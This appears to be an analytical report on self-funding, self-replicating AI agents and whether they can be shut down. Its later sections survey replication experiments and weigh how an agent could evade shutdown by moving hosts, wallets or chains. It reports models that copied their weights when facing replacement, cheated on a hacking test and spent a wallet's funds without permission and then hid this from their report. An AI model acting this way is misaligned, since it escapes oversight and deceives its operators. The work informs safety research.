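The table explains each part, using invented amounts for a small agent that costs 24 dollars a day. The total is realistic for a cheap model. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company cited by Qu and colleagues, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour.

| Cost | What it pays for | Example, per day |
|---|---|---|
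| Inference | Running the model, through a supplier or on rented GPUs | $13 |
| Tools | Outside services, such as web searches and market data | $3 |
| Cloud | The computer that runs the harness, and storage for the agent's memory | $4 |
| Transaction fees | Blockchain fees for payments and token exchanges | $1 |
| Retries | Model and tool calls wasted on failed attempts | $3 |

An agent pays for inference even when it has no customers. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes the "heartbeat" that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, made common in early 2026. The agent wakes at regular intervals, looks for work and does whatever it finds. If it wakes every half hour and each check costs 25 cents, it spends $12 a day on checks alone.

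Because of retries, the cheapest model isn't always the cheapest way to finish a job. If an attempt costs $2 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $20 on average. A model that costs $5 an attempt but succeeds half the time costs $10 per success.

### Why a profitable agent can still go broke

If the agent in the table starts with 200 dollars and earns 10 dollars a day, it loses a net 14 dollars a day and runs out of money in about 14 days.

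If it earns 26 dollars a day on average, it meets Qu and colleagues' condition with two dollars to spare. But its income is uneven. On many days it sells nothing, and on a few it makes a large sale, so the standard deviation of its daily income (roughly, how far a typical day is from the average) is 40 dollars. The chance that its balance ever reaches zero is then about

exp(−2 × drift × balance ÷ variance)

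Here "drift" is the average daily profit, "variance" is the square of the standard deviation, and exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x. In the example, the chance of going broke is exp(−2 × 2 × 200 ÷ 1,600), which is exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, even though the agent makes money on average.

The formula can be derived from the case of an agent with 400 dollars, which can go broke only by losing 200 dollars and then losing another 200. The chance of losing 200 dollars is the same 61 per cent at each stage, so the chance of losing all 400 is 61 per cent of 61 per cent, or 37 per cent. Every further 200 dollars of savings multiplies the risk by 0.61 again, so the risk must have the form exp(−k × balance), where k is the number that keeps the average value of this expression the same from one day to the next. When daily profits follow a bell curve, k is 2 × drift ÷ variance, or 0.0025 in the example.

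Changing one number at a time shows what protects the agent.

| Average daily income | Standard deviation | Starting balance | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | $40 | $200 | 61% |
| $26 | $40 | $1,000 | 8% |
| $26 | $20 | $200 | 14% |
| $30 | $40 | $200 | 22% |
| $24 | $40 | Any amount | 100% |

The last agent exactly breaks even. It meets Qu and colleagues' condition, but a long enough losing streak will eventually empty its wallet. Qu and colleagues expect an agent to keep reserves against bad luck, but their condition doesn't include them. In the example, the agent would need about 1,200 dollars to reduce the risk to 5 per cent.

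The agent's risk of running out of money is greatest at the beginning. If it survives its first year with profits averaging two dollars a day, it will have 930 dollars and a remaining risk of about 10 per cent. A few hundred dollars from a sponsor at the start can therefore help more than a small improvement in earnings.

The formula assumes that each day is independent of the last and that the averages never change. A real agent can do worse than the formula predicts if, for example, it is banned from the only website where it sells its work and permanently loses its income. It can also do better by spending less when money is short.

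Developers who take a share of an agent's profits add another risk. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that hands over part of its surplus once its balance passes a set level. If the developer took everything above 200 dollars, the agent could never save more than that, and a bad run would eventually bankrupt it even if it was usually profitable.

### Why an empty wallet is not the end

A bankrupt company's creditors can ask a court to sell its property and close it, but an agent that pays its suppliers in advance may owe nobody anything when its money runs out. Its private key still works, and its address can still receive money. Hu and Fangting therefore treat an agent without money as frozen, and the "ruin" in the formula is closer to dormancy than to permanent closure.

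To start again, the agent needs its key, its program and its memory. It also needs somebody to start it, because software that isn't running can't detect that money has arrived. If a key service like dstack's holds the key, anyone can launch the approved software in an enclave and the service will hand over the key. They don't have to own the agent or know who made it. An agent could put money in a smart contract to reward whoever restarts it. Masumori and colleagues designed a similar contract, which pays people to trigger its reproduction.

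A dormant agent's funds can also recover without a donor if it holds tokens that were worth too little to sell when it stopped and their price later rises. The agent can then afford to run again, provided that someone pays for the first few minutes.

Dormancy becomes permanent if the agent loses its key or if every copy of its memory disappears, which may happen when a storage contract expires. Otherwise the agent can be restarted, so the 61 per cent in the example is only the chance that it stops at least once. How long it stays stopped depends on whether anyone wants to restart it.

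### Truth Terminal and Freysa

The best-known agents with wallets have earned very little by selling work.

Truth Terminal began as performance art by the artist Andy Ayrey. It appeared on X on 17 June 2024 and attracted attention with provocative and absurd posts. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that it asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin. Fans then launched a token called GOAT in its honour, which reached a valuation of $1 billion in December 2024.

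The 50,000 dollars was a gift. It would cover the example agent's costs for more than five years with no other income, as long as bitcoin kept its value. Most of the billion dollars belonged to other people, because a token's valuation is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, whoever owns them. Hu and colleagues call Truth Terminal the first AI "crypto millionaire", but its wealth came from speculation. People supplied nearly everything else too. Ayrey built the agent, it found its audience on X, and its fans created the token.

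Freysa, which launched in November 2024, came closer to selling something. People paid a fee for each message they sent to try to persuade it to release its prize money. The fee rose as the game went on, and most of it went into the prize. The sender of the 482nd message won about $47,000 by convincing Freysa that its function for paying money out was for taking money in.

The players were paying for a game, so Freysa's income came from a kind of entertainment. But people had designed the game and set its prices, and the agent's only job was to refuse the players' requests. Freysa also did not keep the money, because the prize was its whole balance. The result shows that a single message can persuade an agent to give away everything it has, a risk that the ruin formula leaves out.

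### Spore.fun's tokens

Spore.fun was a more deliberate attempt to make agents support themselves. Marvin Tong of Phala Network created it as a "Hunger Games" for AI agents, which run in Phala's enclaves. A new agent issues its own token, uses money from early buyers to pay for its enclave, and posts on X to keep people interested.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes the rules at the start of 2025. An agent may produce two offspring when its token reaches a "fully diluted valuation" of 500,000 dollars. This valuation is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist, so a billion tokens at a twentieth of a cent each would be enough. Holders of the parent's token vote on what the offspring will be like. If an agent's valuation falls below a certain level, it "dies" and its remaining assets go to its parent. An agent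 can therefore die while it still has money, unlike an ordinary agent that stops because its wallet is empty.

In an earlier field study, *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the platform and saw agents complete every stage of this cycle. Chaffer and colleagues reprint a family tree from late 2024 that already has three generations. This is good evidence that an agent can raise money, pay for its own enclave and reproduce under fixed rules.

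Token sales are much weaker evidence that agents can earn a living. The buyers of a Spore.fun token weren't paying for a service, and many of them presumably hoped to resell at a higher price. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that markets and online attention determine which of these agents succeed, rather than a benchmark chosen in advance. The agents that survive are therefore good at attracting buyers, or lucky. An agent can also sell each token only once, so it has to keep finding new buyers after the first excitement fades.

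An agent also can't count on turning its token valuation into cash. One that owned a tenth of its tokens at the 500,000-dollar threshold would have 50,000 dollars on paper, but selling them all would push down the price and could take the agent below the level at which it dies. Similarly, Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that tokens linked to such agents were worth 10 billion dollars in December 2024, which reflects investors' hopes rather than the agents' earnings.

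### Automaton and agents that sell work

Conway, a project that attracted attention in early 2026, tried to make agents pay their running costs from their earnings. Its open-source Automaton checks its wallet balance at every heartbeat. It spends less when the balance is low, and its agent loop stops when the balance reaches zero. It can use stablecoins to buy Linux servers and model access from Conway Cloud without an account or an identity check.

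Bankless notes that Conway's main parts (wallets, x402 and the heartbeat) already existed. Conway combined them under the rule that an agent must earn enough to keep running. According to Bankless, the design goal is survival rather than any particular task. Buterin criticised the project for reducing human oversight.

The Automaton was meant to support itself by working, but it launched with a design and no record of earnings. People still had to write the software, provide the first money and start the agent. It also depended on Conway Cloud, and according to Bankless, nobody had yet verified whether that service could work at a meaningful scale. Cutting costs when money is short is still sensible. In the earlier example, an agent that could get by on 10 dollars a day during bad weeks would be much less likely to run out of money.

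Moloch Research began testing its agent NAVIR on Akash in June 2025. The group wrote that NAVIR could manage its own servers and earn revenue, although the system still needed work. Without full accounts, such a claim is evidence that money came in, but not that it covered the costs.

The clearest example of income from work, cited by Qu and colleagues, is an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. That is less than 10 cents a post, or about 29 dollars a day. If the agent cost 24 dollars a day to run, it made a small profit. But the cost may have been higher, and one week is too short to show that readers, or the platform that paid for the posts, would tolerate them for long.

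### Can agents do work that people will pay for?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. The index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth 144,000 dollars in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and 200 dollars.

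Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's.

The best rate was 2.5 per cent when the index launched in October 2025. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, though The Decoder gives 16.1 per cent. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), citing Anthropic's comparisons, reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026.

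The last column of the table shows an agent's estimated earnings per attempt if it took on $200 projects and clients paid only for acceptable work.

| Date | Model | Automation rate | Average income per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | $5 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $17 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $42 |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $43 |
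| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $83 |

The Center for AI Safety capped spending on each project at 50 dollars for most models and 150 dollars for Fable 5. It set these limits high enough that few projects would reach them, so average spending was lower. Even so, Fable 5 would have lost money on 200-dollar projects if it averaged more than 32 dollars an attempt. Fable 5.2 can spend up to 83 dollars an attempt and break even, which seems achievable.

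An agent could earn more by choosing its projects. The average project in the index was worth 600 dollars, three times the median, because a few were very large. The Center for AI Safety found that models don't do worse on projects that take people longer. If success is also unrelated to price, Fable 5.2 would earn nearly 250 dollars per attempt across the whole set.

These figures probably overstate what an independent agent would earn. The index supplies the clients, so an agent doesn't have to find them, negotiate or answer complaints. In a real market, an agent that failed six clients in ten would soon have bad reviews. Many freelance websites also require an account tied to a person.

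An agent without a supervisor also has to judge its own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was accurate on the older models used to calibrate it, but on two newer models it accepted two to three times as much work as people did. One of them, GPT-5.5, faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of producing it from a 3D model. A person who opened the project files could see this, but an automated judge that can't use the software well would miss it. A self-funding agent with the same weakness would keep sending out bad work.

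Fable 5.2 is also a closed model. Open-weight models may be several months behind, and the top score on the index more than doubled in four months, so an agent that runs an open-weight model could earn far less than the last row suggests.

Other tests of work had similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that employees of the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The next month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Partly finished work is useful to an employer who can complete it, but a client who ordered a complete product may pay nothing for it.

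Cheaper models can be much worse at working alone. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models had to complete nine-hour workdays at simulated organisations while following their rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, but 13 models completed fewer than 20 per cent. An agent that switches to a cheaper model to save money may lose most of its income.

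### Businesses and trading

Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure revenue and costs together. Two tests from 2025 came close, but much better models have since replaced the ones they used.

Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, has the same structure as the ruin example. Each model starts with 500 dollars, runs a simulated vending machine and pays a daily fee of two dollars. The best model in the first round finished with more than 2,000 dollars on average, but finished its worst run with less than it started with. Qu and colleagues give a likely reason for such uneven results. An agent builds on its own earlier output, so one early mistake, such as a wrong belief about a delivery, can spoil everything that follows.

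In Alpha Arena, held in autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made a profit, and the other four lost roughly 30 to 60 per cent of their money.

Trading is attractive for an agent because it needs no customers and no reputation. But its profits vary so much that, under the ruin formula, it is also the riskiest kind of income. Short trials can't show which agents are good at it. In the earlier example, with an average profit of two dollars a day and a standard deviation of 40, it would take about 1,600 days of accounts to be reasonably confident that the agent was profitable. (By then, the average profit would be twice its standard error, a common statistical threshold.) Two profitable weeks are therefore very weak evidence that a trading agent could support itself.

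### Will falling costs make agents self-funding?

The most common argument that agents will soon pay their own way is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

A year later at that rate, the example agent's 13 dollars of daily inference would cost one dollar. Its three dollars of retries would fall to about 25 cents if they are mostly wasted inference. The other eight dollars pay for tools, servers and transaction fees, which might not get cheaper at all, and GPU rents rose in the winter of 2025–26. If they don't, the agent's total costs would still drop from 24 dollars a day to about 9.25. The agent that earned 10 dollars a day and went broke in two weeks could then cover its costs.

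However, Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of ability, and customers may want the latest models. Prices for the best models have fallen more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) set prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cut these prices by a fifth, to $8 and $40, in November.

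The newest models can also use a great many tokens. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on one set of benchmarks, which is more than the example agent spends in a day. Competition may lower this cost quickly. A week later, OpenAI claimed that its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5 per cent of the cost, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026). If the same ratio held for O'Shei's tasks, each would cost about $1.33.

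An agent doesn't always need the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. An agent with a cheap model competes on equal terms for such work.

A more serious objection is that the price of what agents sell will fall too. Suppose an agent earns 10 dollars a day by selling 20 summaries of company reports at 50 cents each. Cheaper inference lowers every rival's costs too, and customers can have their own AI assistants write the summaries. If the price drops to five cents, the same 20 sales bring in one dollar a day, and the agent would have to sell more than nine times as many to cover even its reduced costs. Competition pushes profits towards zero, and under the ruin formula an agent that makes no profit on average is certain to run out of money.

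An independent agent has no obvious advantage in such a market. It buys inference from the same suppliers as everyone else, while a company that runs thousands of agents can negotiate discounts and pay a person to fix the agents' mistakes.

The best reply is that an agent doesn't need a large market. At 9.25 dollars a day, it needs about 3,400 dollars a year, which is far too little to support a company with even one employee. An agent that watched a small town's planning notices and alerted local builders, for instance, could survive with 37 subscribers who each paid 25 cents a day. Steady income also makes a thin profit much safer. With 40 subscribers, the agent would make a profit of 75 cents a day. If its income varied by only five dollars from day to day, the formula would put its risk of ruin close to zero with only 200 dollars in savings.

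I find this reply convincing as far as costs go, but demand is another matter.

Every payment on a public blockchain is visible, so rivals can find a profitable niche and copy the service at the same cost. Niches with paying customers seem to be rare so far. When Ling and colleagues checked, most of the addresses behind Coinbase's catalogue had earned less than 10 dollars in total, roughly one day's costs for the cheaper agent. Other agents don't yet spend much either. At the top of Hodge's range, they spend 11,000 dollars a month through x402, which would support only about 40 of the cheaper agents. A shortage of customers may therefore hold agents back for longer than the cost of computing.

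## Surviving by copying: when a population of agents outlasts its members

A self-funding agent can lose its host, its customers or its savings at any time. It can outlast such a loss in two ways. Its developer can put a single agent on infrastructure that is hard to interfere with, such as enclaves backed by a shared key service. Or the agent can exist as many copies on ordinary machines, so that losing any one matters little.

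The second way is Level 3 in the scheme of Qu and colleagues. At that level, an agent treats every machine as disposable, and it survives through a "lineage" of copies descended from one another. This differs from a company scaling up by adding servers because each new copy can earn money, adapt and make further copies by itself.

### The copying condition

Qu and colleagues say a lineage becomes practical to sustain when

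copying rate > removal rate

The copying rate counts only copies that work. The paper doesn't take the arithmetic further, but a standard population model, the birth-death process, shows what happens when copies are made faster than they are removed. Suppose each copy starts an average of 0.3 new ones a day, or about one every three days. Hosts and other people remove copies at a rate of 0.2 a day, so a copy lasts five days on average. The population then grows by about 10 per cent a day on average and doubles in about a week.

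The lineage can still die out while it is small. Call the chance of this q for a lineage that begins with one copy. Either someone removes that copy before it reproduces, which has a probability of 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4, or it makes a second copy first, with a probability of 0.6. In the second case there are two lines of descent, and both have to fail, which has a probability of q². So

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

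This equation has two solutions, 2/3 and 1. The chance of extinction within a given number of generations starts at zero and rises with that number, so it levels off at the smaller solution, 2/3. Five copies die out only if all five lines fail, which has a probability of (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent. Each extra copy multiplies the risk by 2/3, much as each extra 200 dollars of savings multiplied the risk of ruin by 0.61 in the earlier example.

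The next table keeps the copying rate at 0.3 a day and changes the removal rate.

| Removal rate per day | Extinction from 1 copy | From 5 copies | From 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.4% | Almost zero |
| 0.2 | 67% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 0.27 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.3 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If removal is at least as fast as copying, extinction is certain but may be slow. If the two rates in the example are swapped, a lineage that starts from one copy lasts five or six days on average, and a thousand copies would take about two months to disappear.

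### Copies have to be paid for

An agent that rents its machines can copy itself only as fast as it saves money. Suppose a new copy needs 50 dollars for its deposit and first few days of running costs. The planning-notice agent from the previous section, with 40 subscribers and a profit of 75 cents a day, would take 67 days to save that much. It would make about 0.015 copies a day, so the lineage could survive indefinitely only if copies lasted more than 67 days on average.

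The copy would also need customers. If parent and copy split the 40 subscribers, each would take in $5 a day and spend $9.25. To keep copying, the agents would have to keep finding new towns. As the good niches fill up, copying slows down while removals continue. In the model, any population with a fixed maximum size eventually dies out, although a large one can last for a very long time. A computer worm has a similar limit even though it has no expenses, because it runs out of vulnerable machines.

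### Failures that reach every copy

Multiplying the risks together, as in (2/3)⁵, is valid only if the copies fail independently. This is the model's weakest assumption, because copies of one agent are alike in nearly every respect. If each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an event that stops all of them, twenty copies face a first-year risk of at least 10 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent, and even a million copies would not bring it below 10 per cent. Such an event is more likely than not to happen within seven years.

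The most obvious shared dependence is the model. If every copy calls the same closed model, the company that serves it can stop them all at once.

Money also makes a population of copies vulnerable. Circle could freeze the USDC of every copy it identified, and identifying them may not be hard, since a parent that pays for its offspring leaves a public record of the payment. Qu and colleagues point out that if all copies use a single wallet, the developer can hinder the whole lineage by withdrawing the funds. Separate wallets would be safest for the lineage, but Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want the income.

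Copies also share the agent's own flaws, so a message that persuades one to give away its money will probably work on the rest. Switching some copies to a different model offers limited protection because, as Allen and colleagues note, different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often defeat another's. Real variety among the copies would help more. Hu and Fangting report that Spore.fun's agents bred successors whose behaviour diverged, but nobody has shown that this protected them from a common failure.

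A traditional worm spreads through a particular vulnerability, and patching that vulnerability stops the worm everywhere. CleverHans, a research website, describes an experimental AI-driven worm that looks for whatever weakness each machine has, so no single patch would stop it. But copies of such a worm can still share a flaw of their own.

### What models have managed in tests

Early tests measured whether a model could make a working copy of itself. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a Fudan University group led by Xudong Pan reported that one open-weight model succeeded in five of ten trials and another in nine. In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues found that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Some used models with only 14 billion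 parameters, small enough to fit on a personal computer. The copies ran on the same machine as the original, so unplugging that machine would have stopped both.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into 20 families of tasks, which cover obtaining a model's weights, getting money and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. On 15 of the 20, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at ordering servers and handling cryptocurrency, but all failed an identity check like those banks use. The institute presented the benchmark mainly as a way to rule out replication, since a model that can do every part separately might still fail to combine them.

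BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* cites the institute's figures, in which scores on simplified replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to more than 60 per cent by mid-2025.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, found in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that agents could break into another machine and leave a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, whereas Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, both reached 33 per cent. The closed models installed copies of an open-weight model because they have no access to their own weights. The success rates also exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused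 more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 15 per cent of all its runs.

Some of the copies made further copies. In one run, an agent on a server in Canada produced a chain of working copies in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the team ended the experiment. That is about one copy an hour, far above the 0.3 a day in the example, but in the experiment the next machine was always available.

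*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) comes closest to testing a population of agents. Individual copies often failed to spread, but the copies already running kept trying until one succeeded, so no single copy was essential.

Anthropic issued the most recent warning. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) says that small models might be months away from spreading across household devices such as television boxes, where nobody could shut them down centrally. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the full sequence. Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2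 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the same rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. Fortune ran such criticism under the heading "Fear isn't evidence." Kurtzer is right that the trials don't show a small model spreading in the real world, but they do show that a freely available model can finish the sequence when the obstacles are minor, so the forecast for smaller models deserves some weight.

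All these tests gave the agents help that they wouldn't get outside a laboratory.

| Test | What the agents were told | What the researchers simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | To copy themselves | The copy stayed on the original machine |
| AI Security Institute | To complete separate tasks | Many outside services, such as cloud companies, were simulations |
| Air and colleagues | To break in and install a copy | Each target had one easy weakness and no other defences |
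| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* | To spread | The network was virtual and had common weaknesses |
| Zhou and Freeman | To spread | The network was simulated, with some security steps removed |

These results concern only the copying rate, because defenders did not look for and remove copies in any of the tests. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days without any removals, each copy would make an average of 0.23 new copies a day. To stop the population from growing, owners would have to find and delete copies within about four days on average, and few people check a television box that often.

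### Is copying onto outside machines out of reach?

Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that replicating onto external infrastructure "remains out of reach". They relied on the 2025 RepliBench results, especially models' failure to pass identity checks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats the benchmark's conclusion that models do not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", the weakest grade on their scale, because the two studies they found point in opposite directions. But their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

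The May 2026 results have made the statement by Allen and colleagues out of date. Models have put working copies on separate machines at several cloud companies, although researchers had rented and weakened those machines beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released much stronger models since.

There is still no evidence of agents doing the same thing lawfully. None of the tests required an agent to earn money, use it to rent a machine and start a copy that covered its own costs. On present evidence, getting the money looks harder than getting the machine. The identity check that stopped models in 2025 may not be much of an obstacle, because an agent can rent from Akash without one.

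Leading developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped it in 2026 from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a model's replication score no longer affects whether the company can release the model.

### Would an agent copy itself without being told to?

Air and colleagues measured only the ability to copy, but they cite two earlier studies of the inclination to do so. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when the task put them under pressure. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

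Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are often mentioned in discussions of AI survival. Fortune (2026) reports that in one, the Hugging Face intrusion, the models were trying to cheat on a hacking test by stealing the answers, after OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. This shows that agents may take access nobody gave them to complete a task, but not that they were trying to survive.

In the other case, according to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026), a model working on a trading app in June used a wallet without permission to pay fees on an Ethereum test network, and left this out of its report. The model took the funds to finish an assigned job, and the tokens were nearly worthless, so the case isn't evidence that it was trying to get money to keep itself running. OpenAI discovered the spending in an audit three months later. A copy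 that went unnoticed for that long would have had plenty of time to make others.

A lineage doesn't need any such inclination if a person tells the first agent to copy itself. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals doing this than about an AI system getting out of control. A company could also leave a population running through neglect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes copies that a company believes it has shut down but that keep using resources and taking actions traceable to the company, without oversight.

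## Whether anyone can shut such an agent down

Outside a laboratory, somebody would try to remove an agent's copies, but some researchers doubt that anyone could stop even a single agent if it ran on infrastructure that no single party controls.

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that an order to terminate such an agent might reach nobody who could carry it out, "not because of defiance, but because of architectural impossibility". Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

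1. At each layer, the operator can't interfere with the agent. Cable companies can't read encrypted traffic, validators have to follow the protocol, chipmakers can't reach into enclaves they have sold, and a machine's owner can't see what an enclave is doing.
2. No single party controls every layer.
3. So no single party can stop the agent.

### Why losing one layer can be enough

Stopping an agent doesn't require control of everything it depends on, because it needs a model, a machine, money and a connection all at once. If it loses any one of them and can't replace it, it stops.

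The first premise also doesn't distinguish interfering with an agent from refusing to serve it. A machine's owner can unplug it even if they can't see into the enclave. Hu and Rong write that a validator who refused certain transactions would break the rules and pay a penalty, but Ethereum doesn't penalise validators for leaving a transaction out of a block.

An agent is more fragile when it depends on many layers. Suppose it has seven suppliers, one for each layer, and each has a 2 per cent chance of cutting it off in any month. The chance that all seven still serve it after a year is 0.98 to the power of 84 (seven suppliers times twelve months), or 18 per cent. If every layer had two suppliers, and the agent stopped only when both cut it off in the same month, its chance of lasting the year would be 97 per cent. This assumes that suppliers decide independently, which they won't if they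 all receive the same court order.

The argument therefore also has to assume that whenever a supplier refuses, the agent can find a replacement in time. Hu and Rong come close to saying this in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, where they point out that an agent under pressure on an ordinary cloud can move to a home computer or a decentralised market. The argument is much more plausible with this assumption, but the assumption has to hold at every layer.

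"Unstoppable" can also mean three different things:

- No single party can stop the agent.
- No group can stop it, even by working together.
- Nobody will stop it in time, although somebody could.

Hu and Rong defend only the first. The third can be true of an ordinary agent. For example, OpenAI could have stopped its wallet-raiding model at any time, but it took three months to notice what the model had done.

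Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say that researchers still have to work out which of these dangers are realistic.

### Who could intervene at each layer

| Layer | Who could intervene | How fast | Who else would suffer | What the agent could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model company, if the model is closed; nobody can recall public weights | Minutes | Few people, or all of a reseller's customers | Another company or an open-weight model |
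| Enclave | The chipmaker or the operators of the key service | Days, and only at the next check | Other users of the same chips or key service | Another enclave design, if its key can move |
| Compute host | The machine's owner | Seconds | Other tenants, if the owner can't tell which job is the agent | Another host, within minutes |
| Blockchain | Validators acting together | Hours to weeks | Possibly everyone on that blockchain | Another blockchain, for money it has already moved |
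| Currency | The stablecoin's issuer | Minutes, once it decides to act | Usually nobody | Ether or bitcoin |
| Network access | The host's internet provider, a gateway company or a government | Minutes for one connection | Everyone who shares the connection | Another gateway or host |
| Social accounts | The platform | Seconds | The agent's followers | A new account with no followers |

The speeds are rough estimates and leave out the time it takes to identify the agent and decide to act.

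The host can shut the agent down fastest, but somebody has to find the host first. On Akash this may be fairly easy, because the blockchain records which wallet leases from which provider. An investigator who knows the agent's wallet can look up the provider and contact it. The agent could use a new wallet for each lease, but it would have to fund each one, and those transfers would usually be public too.

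Finding one host isn't enough to stop an agent that can move. Renting on Akash is so quick that an agent with a backup could be running elsewhere before an official had written to the next provider. Investigators would do better to contact every likely host at once, or to focus on whatever is hardest for the agent to replace, such as a host with enough GPUs to run a very large model.

Hosts can also move to another country. Hu and Rong cite China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, after which miners moved abroad. The network lost about half its computing power in two months and recovered it by the end of the year. But people packed up and shipped those machines, for profits much larger than a typical agent could offer.

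A chipmaker can't open an enclave remotely, but it can withdraw the certificate that authenticates a processor. The enclave keeps running, and the withdrawal affects the agent only when a key service checks the certificate and doesn't release the agent's key. The agent could then move to a different processor. To prevent that, the chipmaker would have to withdraw its certificates for a whole generation of chips, which would harm thousands of innocent customers.

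The key service is a better target because the agent still depends on it when moving between hosts. Whoever controls the list of approved software can remove the agent's version, so that no new machine receives the agent's key. If nobody controls the list, the service's operators could still shut the service down together, but this would also lock out every other agent that relies on it.

Suspending an agent's social media account could end its income, even though its software would keep running. Spore.fun's agents find buyers for their tokens on X, and a replacement account would start with no audience. In June 2025, X suspended the account of ElizaOS, the software framework behind Spore.fun.

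Even a smart contract may depend on a service that others can withdraw. Allen and colleagues describe a "rogue" contract that offers a reward for vandalising a monument and asks a language model whether news reports confirm the crime. Nobody can delete the contract, but it can't pay the reward if the service that connects it to the model refuses the request. Its creator would then need a service without such safeguards.

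### The DAO: changing the ledger

The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract on Ethereum. It raised about 12 million ether in the spring of 2016. On 17 June a thief took 3.6 million ether, then worth about 50 million dollars, by repeating the same request. This worked because the contract sent out money before updating its record of what it had paid.

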